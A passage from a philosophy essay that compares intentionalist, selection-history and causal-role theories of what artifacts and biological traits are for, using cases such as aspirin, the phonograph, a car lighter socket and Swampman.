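- *Evolution.* Either she has communicated the plan to other people and vouched for these beliefs, or she has received the plan together with testimony that its designer holds them.

"Evolution" here means only that people hand plans on.

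Van Eck and Weber (2014), in *Function Ascription and Explanation*, apply the theory to the computer mouse. Its designer, Douglas Engelbart, believed that it could indicate positions on a screen. He had a plan for people to use this capacity to reach a goal, perhaps giving a computer commands without touching the keyboard. He could defend these beliefs, and he passed them on with the plan, for instance to the managers who would have to produce and sell the mouse. The mouse needed no predecessors to have a function. Houkes and Vermaas make the same point about the first nuclear plant.

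Users learn plans from handbooks, salespeople, trainers and advertisements, and sometimes from the shape of the product. They do not need to understand how the product works. When a user buys a new car, the designers' testimony justifies her belief that it will transport her. After five years, she can justify that belief from her own experience.

Houkes argues that designers need not invent a plan, as long as they vouch for it. This answers a possible objection that hardly anyone reads manuals, and that people knew how to use toothbrushes long before the current manufacturers existed. He imagines a driver who exchanges her old car for a similar one with a catalytic converter and keeps filling it with leaded petrol, which clogs the converter. The dealer can tell her that she has misused the car, provided she could have learned that the plan had changed.

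The ICE theory is stricter than Neander's because it demands justification. An inventor needs good reasons, not just hope, to credit an untested device with a function, though she may turn out to be wrong. It is less clear whether she may still credit it with that function once the blade has skidded off the lid and she no longer has grounds for thinking that the device can open cans. Whether villagers can justifiably say that their talismans are for fertility depends on what may count as an account. They can if the village's traditions are enough. If only sound evidence will do, they can't, and intentionalism loses one of the cases that most favoured it.

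Van Eck and Weber point out that this is a theory of when people may ascribe functions, not of functions as properties of objects. In their view, functions help to explain how a device works and why it fails, but are at most a first step towards explaining why anyone produced it. A full explanation of why anyone produced the mouse would mention Engelbart, his plan, his beliefs and the people he told, and would not need the word "function". If they are right, the theory can explain why a thing exists, as Eaton demands, only by appealing to the plan. Houkes and Vermaas can accept this, since they regard plans as more basic than functions.

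### One tablet, two plans

Houkes and Vermaas's own example of a changed use is aspirin. People take an occasional high dose to relieve pain, or a lower dose every day to prevent blood clots. Suppose a man buys a bottle for his headaches and later starts taking aspirin daily on his doctor's advice. He now believes that aspirin can prevent clots and that the daily doses will protect him partly because it can. His doctor's word justifies the belief. The doctor learned the plan from the researchers who worked it out, and passed it on to him. The man therefore meets all three conditions, and he is right to say that the tablet in his hand is for preventing clots, even if the factory made and labelled it as a painkiller.

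The tablet is still for pain too, because it has each function relative to a different plan. If the purpose it was made for determined its function, the tablet could only ever be a painkiller. Houkes and Vermaas reject that view as too inflexible, because people keep finding new uses for old things.

The ICE theory also implies when thalidomide acquired its new function. The relief it brought Sheskin's leprosy patient was at first an unplanned effect. That effect became a function once a doctor had reason to expect it and told others how to obtain it. This might be well before there was a market for the new use, which Andriani and colleagues would use to date the function.

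Houkes and Vermaas add that an object is an artifact only if somebody intentionally produced it for some purpose. Without this restriction, planets and taxi drivers would be artifacts, because engineers have plans for using planets to speed up space probes and travellers have plans for using taxi drivers. Use plans then determine what kind of artifact an object is, and the purpose in the plan can differ from the purpose of production. The original intent makes the aspirin tablet an artifact but does not settle what it is for.

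### When makers and users disagree

Thomas Edison thought of his 1877 phonograph as a machine for taking dictation, teaching public speaking and preserving the last words of the dying. Reproducing music was almost an afterthought, and Eaton adds that Edison was still resisting that use when he entered the phonograph business a decade later. If the maker's intention decides what an artifact is for, phonographs remained dictation machines no matter how many people bought them for music.

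Intentionalists usually respond by widening the class of people whose intentions count. Houkes says that "designer" names a role that users can play. Gardeners discovered that beer keeps slugs away from vegetables and told other gardeners, so they designed this use of beer without any involvement from the brewers. Thomasson imagines that Americans import Chinese chopsticks solely to sell and wear as hair ornaments. She counts this as a minimal kind of making, although nobody alters the chopsticks. Juvshik describes a similar real case. A manufacturer made a figure-eight device for descending a rope, climbers began using it to belay one another, and the manufacturer then advertised it for both purposes.

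Not all of a maker's intentions for a product determine its function. A company may produce a phone to increase its market share, but that is not the phone's function. Houkes and Vermaas can exclude this intention because the plan the company communicates to its customers is about making calls.

Juvshik also describes islanders who find a teapot on the beach, take it for a flowerpot and plant flowers in it. He thinks they are wrong about what it is, because to turn one artifact into another, people must know that it is not already what they want it to be, and must intend to change it. Unlike the islanders, the climbers knew that their device was not already what they wanted it to be.

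Counting users as makers whenever they establish a new use is a reasonable reply, but it leaves very little of the idea that the original maker decides an artifact's function. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith argued against Thomasson that when people no longer use a type of artifact for its maker's purpose, the users' concept of it seems decisive. On this view, intentionalists can agree with him and still maintain that a function requires somebody's intention.

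### Why a whim is not enough

If a user's intention can create a function, even a passing intention seems to be enough. On Neander's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets it, hammering becomes a function of a shoe's heel as soon as a woman uses it to drive in a nail. But most people would say she has only used the heel as a hammer.

Juvshik thinks the difference between using an object as a paperweight and turning it into one depends on what people intend. Someone who puts a teapot on a pile of papers usually means to leave it there for an hour. To make it a paperweight, she must intend a lasting change and act on that intention. The object must also be physically able to do the job, which rules out a feather, although Juvshik isn't sure what to say about a whole culture that treated feathers as paperweights. Acceptance by other people can also settle what an object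 is for. If a family keeps a rock by the door and everyone treats it as the doorstop, a visitor who carries it back to the garden has misused it.

These conditions exclude the shoe, but they don't clearly exclude the cook who scrubs her pots with a fork. Juvshik thinks a teapot would become a paperweight if its owner meant it to be one and used it as nothing else for her entire life. The fork could become a scrubber in the same way, which Eaton denies. Asking whether the cook could rebuke someone for misusing the fork doesn't help much. She could object if a guest ate with it, but perhaps only because it is her fork.

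Houkes and Vermaas rely on communication instead. On their account, a screwdriver is not a paint-can opener, though people open cans with it, because no socially established plan gives it that role. But requiring communication does not rule out whims, because Houkes allows, as a borderline case, a designer who communicates a plan only to herself by memorizing it, and the cook could do that. He also counts the hijackers of September 2001 as designers, since they devised and shared a plan for using airliners as bombs. Their plan lacked the social and legal standing that professional designers' plans have, but their intentions were as definite as any engineer's. The theory can therefore separate proper use from mere use, but by appealing to institutions rather than intentions.

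### Accidents and unplanned paths

Chemists who were trying to make a new refrigerant produced Teflon by accident. The first synthetic dye was a failed treatment for malaria, and the first popsicle was a fruit drink that Frank Epperson left outside with a stick in it on a freezing night. Eaton uses such cases to argue that artifacts do not always result from the planning that intentionalists describe. In her view, what matters is that someone noticed a useful result and selected it for reproduction.

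The intentionalist can agree that the inventor's first intention failed and point to a later one. Spencer Silver set out to make a strong glue and got a very weak one, which another designer later found ideal for removable notes. Houkes says that there were two plans, and that Silver's material failed relative to the first but succeeded relative to the second. Neander's condition also allows for this, because someone can select a thing for a purpose without having made it for that purpose.

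Accidents therefore refute only the view that the intention must come before the object. Eaton and the intentionalist still disagree about the first popsicle, though neither thinks the drink had a function while it froze overnight. If Epperson picked it up in the morning and decided it would make a good treat, Neander could say it had a function from that moment. Eaton would not attribute a function to it until people made more popsicles because the first had pleased someone.

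The path that people wear between a kitchen and a vegetable garden is a harder case, because there may never be a moment like Epperson's morning. At first the path is a by-product, like a woodcarver's shavings, and an intentionalist can say it has no function. It acquires one when somebody adopts it, for example by sweeping off the leaves or telling visitors to keep to it. Juvshik's account permits this, because a person can adopt a thing without altering it.

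But a path may serve a household for decades without anyone sweeping it or thinking about it. Houkes is unwilling to say that people who stroll through a park have a use plan for the grass, because almost everything would then have one. It seems right to be equally reluctant about people who walk along a path to their vegetables. Houkes has a good answer for rafts and hairpins, whose designers nobody can name. He says that somebody did design them, and that generations of successful use have since made the designer's testimony unnecessary. But the path may have had no designer at all. An intentionalist must say either that the path is not for walking on, or that the walkers' habits amount to an intention about it.

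### Where the intention is

Eaton objects that only magic could put a maker's goal into an object. Intentionalists reply that the object need only be related to the goal. Houkes and Vermaas call an artifact's function "a highly relational property", which depends both on the object's physical makeup and on the beliefs and actions of its designers and users. Money shows that such a relation can be enough. When a central bank withdraws a banknote, people can no longer pay with it, although the note has not physically changed. Eaton's own theory also relies on something outside the object, because it bases a spoon's function on the history of earlier spoons.

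This reply removes the magic, but it doesn't explain why the maker's goal should be a standard for the object as well as for the maker. If the can opener fails to open cans, the inventor has failed to do what she wanted, but it is a further claim that the device has failed to do what it should. Eaton grants that an intention can supply a standard for recognising breakage and misuse, but she doubts that it is always the right one. She compares function with meaning. A traveller who means to ask for soup may ask for soap instead, because the meaning of the word he uses doesn't depend on what he has in mind.

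An intentionalist can accept the comparison between functions and word meanings, since words would mean nothing if people had never used them with intentions. But those intentions belong to a whole community, and no single speaker decides what a word means. If functions are like this, they still depend on intentions, but an artifact may come to be for something its maker never had in mind.

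## Function from a history of selection and copying

A garden path that nobody planned may still be there because it is good for walking on. People take it because it leads to the vegetables, and their feet keep the weeds down. In 1973 Larry Wright built a theory of function on this kind of "because". He held that the function of a thing X is to do Z if two conditions hold:

- X is there because it does Z.
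- Z is a result of X's being there.

Godfrey-Smith quotes the formula from one of Wright's later books. It separates functions from by-products. A heart both pumps and thumps, but animals have hearts because hearts pump, so pumping is the function and thumping is a by-product. The requirement that Z be a result rules out cases like a cork on a pond. The cork is at the surface because it floats, but being at the surface does not make it float, so floating is not its function.

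Taken literally, the formula fails for a heart that has never beaten. The heart can't be there because it pumps, but it is still for pumping. The formula also counts too many effects as functions. Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, cites Christopher Boorse's example of a hornet whose buzzing frightens a farmer out of killing it. The buzzing continues because it frightens him, but few people would say it is for frightening farmers.

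### What earlier hearts did

Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory handles both cases by basing a thing's function on its ancestry. A thing has what she calls a *direct proper function* if it is a copy, in a broad sense that includes biological inheritance, and if something its ancestors did helps to explain why the copying continued. Hearts are for pumping blood because animals whose hearts pumped lived to have offspring with hearts. A heart that has never beaten has the same ancestry, so it has the same function but fails to perform it. A deaf ear is still for hearing for the same reason. The hornet's buzzing is not for frightening farmers unless hornets inherited it from ancestors that survived by frightening farmers with it.

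In *Biofunctions*, Millikan adds a condition, because otherwise every stage in a repeating cycle would have a function. Rain refills the lakes from which new clouds form, but rain is not for making clouds. She requires that, at some point, some members of the population had the trait and others did not, and those with it did better because of the effect in question. Biologists call this selection *for* the effect. Hearts, for example, were selected for pumping, and their thumping was a by-product.

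These conditions make the theory more precise than Wright's, but they leave it unclear whether the garden path has a function, since nobody copied it from another path and there were no competing paths.

### A shade of brown with no ancestors

Suppose a chameleon settles on a branch and turns the exact brown of the bark, a shade no chameleon has ever turned before. The colour hides it from predators and seems to be for hiding it. But this shade wasn't copied from an earlier one, so it can't have a direct proper function.

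Millikan starts from the mechanism that rearranges the chameleon's pigment. Selection favoured this mechanism for matching the skin to whatever lies beneath it, not for producing any particular colour. On a brown branch, the mechanism does this by turning the skin the same shade of brown. The brown skin then has a *derived proper function*, which it gets from the function of the mechanism that produced it. Millikan makes the same point about honeybees, whose dances direct other bees to nectar. A bee may perform a dance that none of its ancestors performed, because they never found nectar in that direction, and the dance is still for sending the others there.

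The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that intentions work in the same way. On Millikan's view, the human capacity to form intentions evolved, and an intention has the direct function of producing whatever will achieve its purpose. When an inventor sets out to make a can opener, her device gets the function of opening cans from her intention, even if the design is completely new and the device doesn't work. Millikan notes in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that the mechanisms that produce such things sometimes operate in abnormal conditions, so their products can't always do what they are for. An ordinary can opener gets its function from two sources, since people have copied can openers for opening cans and its maker also intended it to open them.

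Reading may also have a derived function, although by Gould and Vrba's rule it was only an effect of the brain. A young sea otter learns from its mother what to eat. Millikan says the learning mechanism is for getting it to eat whatever its mother eats, so if the mother eats sea urchins, the habit the young otter acquires is for collecting and eating sea urchins. People learn to read through similarly general abilities, and she sees no reason to deny that what they learn has a derived function. The neurologist who says something has gone wrong when a stroke patient can no longer read may then be speaking literally.

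In *Teleological functional explanations*, Capraru objects that derived functions don't follow from direct ones. One can say without contradiction that the chameleon's mechanism is for camouflage, that it works by producing matching colours, and that this particular brown has no function. If so, "proper function" names two different things. A defender might reply that chameleons have reproduced the match between skin and background, and that the brown is one half of that match. Capraru answers that this won't work for a pen, because a stranger may use it decades later on another continent, and it matches nothing in particular when it leaves the factory.

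But the pen does match the intention of the people who designed it, which is the match Millikan needs, so it is a weak counterexample. The original complaint still applies, because one still has to add that half of a matching pair takes on the function of the whole pair.

### From breeders to toolmakers

Most artifacts are not new inventions, and Eaton thinks a history of selection is enough to give these their functions. She starts with domesticated animals, which people have shaped but not built. A breeder picks the animals with the traits she wants from a varied population, separates them from the rest and lets only them mate. Basset hounds have long, hanging ears because breeders wanted dogs to track small game, and the ears help trap scent. The ears also reduce air circulation and make the dogs prone to infection, but breeders did not select them for these effects.

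Eaton points out that nobody selects anything in nature; some organisms simply fail to survive and reproduce. The word "selection" is a better description of what breeders do, and of what people do when they choose among tools. Tools vary through invention, deliberate modification and chance, and people keep making the variants that do something they value.

The table fork developed through selection and copying. Early forks had two widely spaced tines for carving and serving. Later ones had three and then four tines, which were better at carrying food to the mouth. Once people had forks to spear their food, table knives no longer needed points, and blunt ones appeared. Nobody invented the table fork at a particular moment, so there may be no original intention behind it.

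The analogy has limits. Eaton grants that artifacts don't reproduce themselves, have no genes and don't form species. Artiga adds that competition matters less for artifacts than copying does. An umbrella would be for keeping off rain even if no other type had ever existed, as long as people had copied it because it kept them dry. This seems right. Competition shows which of a biological trait's effects mattered to its survival, but the people who copy umbrellas can often tell us why they copy them.

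The theory still involves intentions, as an intentionalist will point out, because breeders and umbrella makers act on purpose. But function depends on why people chose to make more of something, and those people need not share the original maker's plan. Crawford Elder, another philosopher, goes further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats both floor lamps and cats' whiskers as *copied kinds*. Each has a characteristic shape, a function that explains why that shape is copied, and a usual place among other things. Elder holds that the history of copying "reaches forward through the artisan's motions", largely independently of what she wills. An acknowledged drawback is that neckties don't qualify as a copied kind, since they seem to have no proper function.

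Beth Preston, who adopts Millikan's direct functions but not her derived ones, agrees that makers' intentions have their own history. People who grow up with plates learn to want plates, and potters learn to intend to make them. Preston concludes that it makes no sense to ask whether the purpose or the function came first, since both are "produced and reproduced through the self-same social process".

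That is convincing for plates. The phonograph looks like a better case for the intentionalist, since Edison had purposes for it before anyone had copied it. Preston could answer that Edison inherited those purposes even though the machine was new, because people had taken dictation and treasured the last words of the dying long before 1877.

### When the new use takes over

Americans have not hunted with basset hounds for a very long time, but breeders still select for long ears, now because people find them cute. The ears have kept their shape, but Eaton says their function has changed because breeders maintain them for a new reason. More generally, a new use becomes a thing's function when success in that use begins to explain why people go on making or keeping things of that kind. The old use stops being the function when it no longer helps to explain this.

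The rule works only if recent history counts for more than ancient history. Bassets would not have long ears today if their ancestors had never tracked game, just as ostriches would not have wings if their ancestors had never flown. In 1994 Godfrey-Smith proposed what philosophers now call a recent-history account, on which a trait's function depends on the selection that has recently maintained it, so ostrich wings are no longer for flying. Millikan had suggested something similar a year earlier, reasoning that if a trait now serves a new function, it has probably been under selection for that function more recently.

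By Eaton's account, the phonograph soon came to be for playing music because that was what buyers wanted. Over the following decades, manufacturers tried cylinders and then discs, made the discs of hard rubber, shellac, celluloid and finally vinyl, and kept whatever served listeners best. Playing music therefore became the phonograph's function once people were making phonographs because earlier ones had played music well. When it became the function did not depend on when a phonograph first played a tune or on what Edison eventually thought. After digital music arrived in the 1980s, the main buyers became disc jockeys, who speed up, reverse and scratch records by hand, and audiophiles, who prefer the sound. Eaton calls this later change an exaptation.

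She is right about the disc jockeys, but the audiophiles are still playing music. Millikan's relevant principle is to describe a function as generally as the explanation of how the thing works allows. If fruit flies evolve thick skins under constant heat, the skins will also protect them from cold by the same process. Millikan agrees with the philosopher Elliott Sober that the skins are for insulation, so a fly that moves somewhere cold has not found a new use for them. Similarly, an audiophile who buys a turntable for its sound is using it for its existing function, playing music.

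### The lighter socket in figures

Carmakers now typically sell the cigarette lighter itself as an optional extra, as Eaton notes. Invented figures can show how a socket for lighters might come to be for powering devices. Suppose carmakers decide what to fit based on what buyers have recently wanted, and the alternative to a socket is a plain panel. For each period, we can ask how many sockets they would still fit if sockets had been unable to light cigarettes for the past few years, and how many if sockets had instead been unable to power devices.

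| Period (all figures invented) | Sockets per 1,000 cars | Without lighting cigarettes | Without powering devices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smokers' years | 1,000 | 50 | 990 |
| Years of habit | 1,000 | 900 | 980 |
| Mixed years | 1,000 | 700 | 600 |
| Device years | 1,000 | 980 | 100 |

In the smokers' years, 950 of the sockets depend on lighting cigarettes and only 10 on powering devices, so the socket is for lighting cigarettes. A driver who runs a lamp from it is like the cook who scrubs pots with her fork. By the device years, only 20 sockets depend on lighting cigarettes and 900 depend on powering devices, so the socket is for powering devices, though it looks the same.

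In the mixed years, 300 fewer sockets would sell if they could not power lighting, and 400 fewer if they could not power devices, so the socket has both functions. The remaining 300 sockets go to buyers who would want one for either use alone. Our test credits these sales to neither use, although a socket that did neither would not sell. Counting lost sales therefore underestimates how much uses contribute when one can substitute for the other.

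The years of habit are harder for the theory to explain. Fewer people smoke, hardly anyone has a device to plug in, and carmakers fit most of the sockets because their dashboards already have holes for them. Philip Kitcher raised the same difficulty in biology with a case that Capraru retells. Long ago, selection favoured a wing pattern that camouflages certain moths. Recently a few moths with better patterns appeared, but insecticide happened to kill them. The old pattern has survived by luck, yet it still seems to be for camouflage.

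Godfrey-Smith accepted the consequence that if inertia preserves many traits, many statements about their functions are false. Peter Schwartz proposed instead that a trait keeps a function as long as selection once favoured it for that effect and it still sometimes has the effect. Millikan finds this sensible. On Schwartz's proposal, lighting cigarettes would be a function of the car's socket throughout the years of habit, and even in the device years while a few drivers still use it for that. This agrees with Eaton's remark that the socket now serves lighters only secondarily.

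Millikan warns that questions about what would have happened without something often have no definite answer. Her example is what human beings would have instead of shoulders. The table avoids this problem by stipulating a plain panel as the alternative, but carmakers might have fitted some other outlet.

Her principle of general description also raises the question of whether the socket's function changed at all. It supplies current to a phone charger just as it did to the lighter, so perhaps its function was always to supply current. She can answer that a thing usually has a series of functions, some more immediate than others. The socket's immediate function is still to supply current, but its further function has changed from getting cigarettes lit to keeping devices running. An exaptation can therefore replace a thing's further functions without changing its immediate one.

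### Function without redesign

Gould and Vrba reserve "function" for the use that shaped a feature, so powering a phone remains an *effect* of the socket as long as carmakers leave its design alone, and looking cute remains an effect of the basset's ears. Eaton borrows their word "exapted", but she also counts a use that maintains a feature as its function. On her account, if companies now make thalidomide because it works against multiple myeloma, then treating multiple myeloma is what it is for, even though nobody has changed the molecule.

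The difference matters for the sutures in a young mammal's skull. Millikan agrees with Darwin that they did not arise for the sake of birth, and she denies that easing birth is their proper function. She proposes reserving the word "exaptation" for traits like these, which help another trait do its job without having been selected for that help. She also gives the example of a flying fish's weight, which brings it back to the water. But if selection has been keeping the sutures open because this eases birth, a recent-history theorist should say that easing birth is their function. If no mammals ever appeared whose skulls closed too early, there was nothing to select against, and Millikan is right. Biologists would have to determine which is true, and few people who call the sutures useful will know the answer.

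### Swampman and the first zipper

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined an accident in a swamp that produces a molecule-for-molecule replica of him, now known as Swampman. Swampman's heart pumps as well as Davidson's, but it did not descend from earlier hearts. On a theory that bases function on ancestry, his heart is therefore not for pumping, and it would not be malfunctioning if it stopped. This is hard to believe, since a doctor would treat Swampman's heart attack the same way as Davidson's.

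Capraru accepts that Swampman's organs have no functions and cites Karen Neander's argument that this is less strange than it sounds. Millikan's more general defence is that she never meant to analyse the ordinary word "function". She compares her theory to the discovery that water is H₂O, which revealed what the stuff people had been talking about really is. If purposes in the actual world all turn out to depend on histories of this kind, an imaginary creature without a history is no more of a counterexample than an imaginary liquid that merely looks like water. The defence is fair, but it gives up the claim that people are thinking about history when they say what a heart is for.

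Swampman also shows how little of intentionalism Millikan accepts. Suppose he designs a can opener that works. In her theory, a device can derive a function from an intention because intentions have an evolutionary history. Swampman's intentions have no such history, so on her account his can opener is not for opening cans. An intentionalist can say that it is, provided Swampman can have intentions at all.

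Human inventors have ancestors, so on Millikan's theory the first working zipper was already for fastening clothes. Preston can't say this, because her theory has no derived functions. Eaton replies that inventions are less new than they seem, since even the phonograph had forerunners. About twenty years before Edison, Léon Scott made a device that recorded sounds but could not play them back. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the first machine to play a sound back had no ancestors that had done so, and a lineage of recorders can't explain why it was for playback. One can say that the machine had no function until people made a second, as Eaton would say of Epperson's first popsicle. But Artiga reports that most writers on artifacts think it very plausible that a first specimen can have a function.

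### How much copying is enough

Millikan declines to say how much selection and copying a thing needs before it has a function. She would not settle, for example, whether a second popsicle that Epperson made because the first had pleased someone would already be for giving pleasure, or whether people would have to make a hundred. Traits range from those that have barely affected what later generations inherited to those that have driven every alternative to extinction, and she sees no benefit in drawing a line between them. She is willing to say that some of a collie's behaviour is for herding sheep, however small a proportion of dogs behave like collies.

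Capraru treats function as a matter of degree. If a pig's ears once frightened off a wolf, and the pig lived to have descendants, the incident would be among the causes of the descendants' ears but would explain almost nothing about why they have them. The more often pigs' ears scared off wolves, the more this would explain, and eventually the ears would have a second function. A smartphone is already for playing music, though less than it is for communicating.

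This suits the socket, where the invented losses run from 10 to 950 without a natural break. People sometimes need a line anyway. For example, many warranties cover only damage from proper use, so a court may have to decide whether a driver was misusing her socket when it burned out. The court can draw that line for legal reasons, without finding it in the history of cars.

### Intention and copying as two dimensions

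Artiga proposes that artifact function has an intentional side and a reproductive side. In a *paradigm* case, an artifact has the function F because people have reproduced things of its type partly because they do F, and someone with control over it designs, makes or intends to use it for F. Hammers and umbrellas meet both conditions. Meeting one is enough for a *marginal* function. A thing that meets neither, such as a rock that happens to block the wind, has no function.

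An amulet and the first zipper each have a marginal function because of what people intend them to do, although no amulet has ever protected anyone. A totem pole has a marginal function because it strengthens a group's sense of identity and the group keeps making totem poles partly because of this effect, even though nobody may intend or notice it. Pure intentionalists have trouble accounting for such unnoticed functions, which sociologists call *latent*.

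Under the condition about control, some idle thoughts don't give an object a function. A person in her living room can't make the Eiffel Tower into a bird's nest by deciding that it is one. But the control required can be slight. Artiga says that a man who deliberately leaves a plant uncut because his neighbour is allergic to it has given the plant the function of annoying her.

This theory describes exaptation well. When the first driver runs a lamp from the lighter socket, her own socket immediately gains a marginal function. As carmakers begin fitting sockets because drivers want to power things, that function moves closer to the paradigm and lighting cigarettes moves further from it. This change can happen without a specific date on which one function replaces the other.

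A drawback of this view is that it makes scrubbing pots a function of the cook's fork, if only a marginal one, which Eaton denies. Artiga similarly says that a coin someone uses as a screwdriver remains a coin, because its function in exchange is much more central. This reasoning explains why the fork is still a fork, but not why most people would deny that it is for scrubbing at all. It is also odd to call the first zipper's function marginal when its inventor knew exactly what it was for.

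Artiga maintains that this is one kind of function with two dimensions, much as flying and having feathers both affect how typical a bird is. But either dimension is enough on its own to give a thing a function. Capraru's objection to Millikan therefore seems to apply here too, since we still need an explanation of why being intended for a use and being copied for it give a thing the same property.

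### Copying that serves a goal

Capraru tries to supply the missing explanation by adding a clause about goals. On this account, a thing has the function of causing an effect if the explanation of its origin makes it normal for the thing to cause that effect and for the effect to contribute to the goals of whatever produced the thing. Capraru's term for a goal is *homestate*, a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points by adjusting to disturbances. Being at home is a homestate for a pigeon that flies home from wherever someone releases it. A candle flame straightens after a gust, but being upright is not a homestate for it, because the surrounding air pushes it back and the flame itself adjusts nothing.

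The clause replaces Millikan's requirement of selection. Kitcher's moths are no longer a problem for the account, because the wing pattern helped recent moths to survive and reproduce, both homestates of moths, whether or not the pattern had competitors. The account still excludes pointless cycles. For example, compulsive self-harm releases endorphins, whose rewarding effect leads to more self-harm. But the patient does not seek endorphins in order to perpetuate the harm, so perpetuating it is not the endorphins' function.

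The same clause covers artifacts. A designer's intention explains why her can opener exists, and opening cans serves her goals. Her intention can set a standard for the device because her ancestors normally survived by fulfilling their intentions. When several people produce a thing, it can have a different function for each. A bridge's function may be trade for the public authorities, beauty for the architect, and winning votes for a politician.

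Capraru uses relevance to explain how traits lose functions. The flights of distant ancestors helped cause an ostrich's wings, but they are too remote to determine what is normal for those wings now. This account avoids choosing a fixed number of generations as a cutoff. However, it makes a function depend on which past events are relevant to an explanation, and Capraru admits that relevance can vary with what the person asking wants to know. Someone interested in where ostrich wings came from will find the ancient flights highly relevant. Capraru replies that nearer ancestors carry more weight in determining what is normal now, which is reasonable but close to restating the recent-history view.

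The clause counts the goals of those who produced a thing, and its users are not usually among them. A driver who charges her phone from a socket made for cigarette lighters did not help produce the socket, so her use gives it no function by Capraru's standard, though it may give it a marginal one by Artiga's. If carmakers notice that drivers do this and install sockets in next year's cars to please them, the new sockets will be for charging phones, but hers will still be for lighting cigarettes, even if it is identical.

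## Function from present role or present use

A driver can charge her phone from a car socket meant for lighting cigarettes. A mechanic can explain how by saying that the socket supplies current, without knowing who designed it or why carmakers kept fitting it. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, built a theory of function on explanations of this kind. He thought that, in science at least, people mention a thing's function to explain what some larger system can do, whereas most philosophers had assumed that they mention it to explain why the thing is there.

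### Functions as contributions to a system

Cummins defines function relative to an *analysis*, an explanation that breaks down something a system can do into simpler things that its parts can do. Suppose A is an analysis of how a system *s* can do ψ. Relative to A, the function of a part *x* in *s* is to do φ if and only if two conditions hold:

- *x* can do φ in *s*.
- A explains appropriately and adequately how *s* can do ψ, and does so partly by citing the fact that *x* can do φ in *s*.

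A toilet cistern refills after each flush and stops at the same level (ψ). When the tank empties, a float sinks and its arm opens a valve. Water comes in and lifts the float, which pushes the arm up until the valve closes. The float can move the arm as the water rises and falls (φ), and the explanation of how the cistern refills to the same level depends on this, so moving the arm is the float's function. Neither condition mentions a designer or any earlier floats. If the float cracks and a tenant ties an empty plastic bottle to the arm, the bottle has the same function, and it would even if it had fallen in and caught there by chance.

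This relativity explains why it sounds right to say that the heart functions as a pump but not as a noise-maker. People usually have the circulation of the blood in mind, and the noise plays no part in explaining that. Cummins allows that if the sound of the heartbeat helped to explain some psychological capacity, making the sound would be a function of the heart too.

One objection to the definition is that it turns every effect into a function. Each part of the circulatory system makes a sound, for example, so the heart would have the function of adding its throb to the total noise. Cummins answers that this analysis explains very little. An analysis is more worthwhile when the parts' abilities are much simpler than the whole's and different in kind, and when the organisation connecting the parts is more complex. Adding up small noises to get a large one does badly on all three criteria.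 He admits that talk of functions is therefore appropriate to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary.

He also argues that history is irrelevant to most functional explanation. The pointer of an ordinary sundial is there because it casts a shadow, but only in the sense that somebody put it there for that reason. Suppose instead that the pointer is a piece of a ruined building that fell onto a mosaic, and that local people have used it to tell the time for centuries. The pointer is then for telling the time, even though that isn't why it is there.

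Nobody put the parts of organisms in place either, and Cummins denies that natural selection explains why they are there. Many freshwater protozoans have a small chamber, the contractile vacuole, that pumps out excess water. Some marine protozoans have one too, although their problem is too little water. He concludes that what vacuoles do has no effect on the process that gives an organism one. On his account, mutations alter the inherited plan, and selection can only weed out organisms with bad plans.

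An etiological theorist can accept nearly all of this. Cummins grants that selection may explain why protozoans with vacuoles still exist, and Millikan needs little more, because her theory is about why a kind of thing persists. His argument does show that a biologist can explain how a protozoan avoids bursting in fresh water without knowing its ancestry. The two approaches also differ when conditions change. Cummins thinks flight would still be a function of pigeons' wings if it no longer helped pigeons survive, whereas on a recent-history account the wings would eventually lose that function.

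### What people regularly do with a thing

In a footnote, Cummins allows that standard use can also give a thing a function. If he always sharpens his knives on a certain stone, that is what the stone is for. By this test, the cook's fork would be for scrubbing pots. Eaton discusses a more cautious view, *conventionalism*, which holds that an artifact is for whatever people regularly do with it. If "people" means a whole community, one cook can't change what her fork is for. The view also implies that the phonograph was for playing music, because buyers used it that way whatever Edison wanted.

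The paper-clip survey, which Eaton takes from the engineer Henry Petroski, is a problem for conventionalism because only one clip in ten holds papers together. A conventionalist could reply that losing a clip isn't a way of using it, and that holding papers may still be the most common use if people use the other clips for a dozen different jobs. But if another survey found that people clean their fingernails with two clips in ten, hardly anyone would conclude that paper clips are for cleaning fingernails.

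Appealing to what a thing can do under normal conditions doesn't help much. As Eaton points out, "normal" can't mean "usual", since a car bumper performs its function only in a collision. If it means "appropriate to a bumper", we must already know what bumpers are for to identify those conditions.

A better reply is that a convention is a shared standard, which can survive even if people often ignore it. Most drivers can exceed a speed limit without changing it. A shop would probably refund a box of clips that couldn't hold papers, but not one that was useless for cleaning fingernails. We can find out what shops refund without first deciding what clips are for, so this version isn't circular. However, it bases function on what people expect of a thing rather than on what they do with it, which brings it close to Searle's view that money depends on collective acceptance.

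### Contributing to a goal

Boorse also looks to the present, but he requires more than Cummins does. He defines a function as a contribution to a goal of a *goal-directed* system, as when a spoon helps someone eat soup. He works in a tradition that goes back to the philosopher Ernest Nagel. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, Nagel held that a part has a function only relative to a goal state of the larger system.

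Goals give a reason to count some effects as functions and not others. Neurons produce heat as well as electrical signals, and Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, object that a theory like Cummins's has to treat both as functions. An animal's survival depends on the signals, while the heat is incidental. But they also find problems with Boorse's goal-based theory. A system can apparently be goal-directed without having parts with functions, or have such parts without being goal-directed. And if a part's function is its own contribution to a goal, it is hard to explain why a part that contributes nothing is malfunctioning.

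Dong and Piccinini defend a revised account, which Piccinini had proposed with Corey Maley in 2017. On this account, a function is a contribution that a *type* of trait regularly makes to organisms' goals, and the things that contribute need not be goal-directed themselves. The goals are survival, development, reproduction and helping others. They require the contribution to be regular to exclude luck. Suppose a woman with a headache goes out for painkillers, and a bomb destroys her office while she is at the pharmacy. Her headache saved her life, but headaches aren't for escaping bombs. The contribution must also come at an appropriate rate in an appropriate situation, so digestion that slows during hard exercise is not malfunctioning.

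On the revised account, exaptation can create a function before selection acts on the new use. If a mutation lets bacteria digest a new sugar and this regularly helps them to survive, digesting that sugar is already a function. Shading the water would likewise be a function of the black heron's wing. A newly invented gadget can have a function too. But the listed goals are biological, and a turntable doesn't obviously serve any of them. To cover turntables, the account must also include what people want, and it then needs a rule for whose wants count when makers and users disagree.

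### A lucky nut and a cracked float

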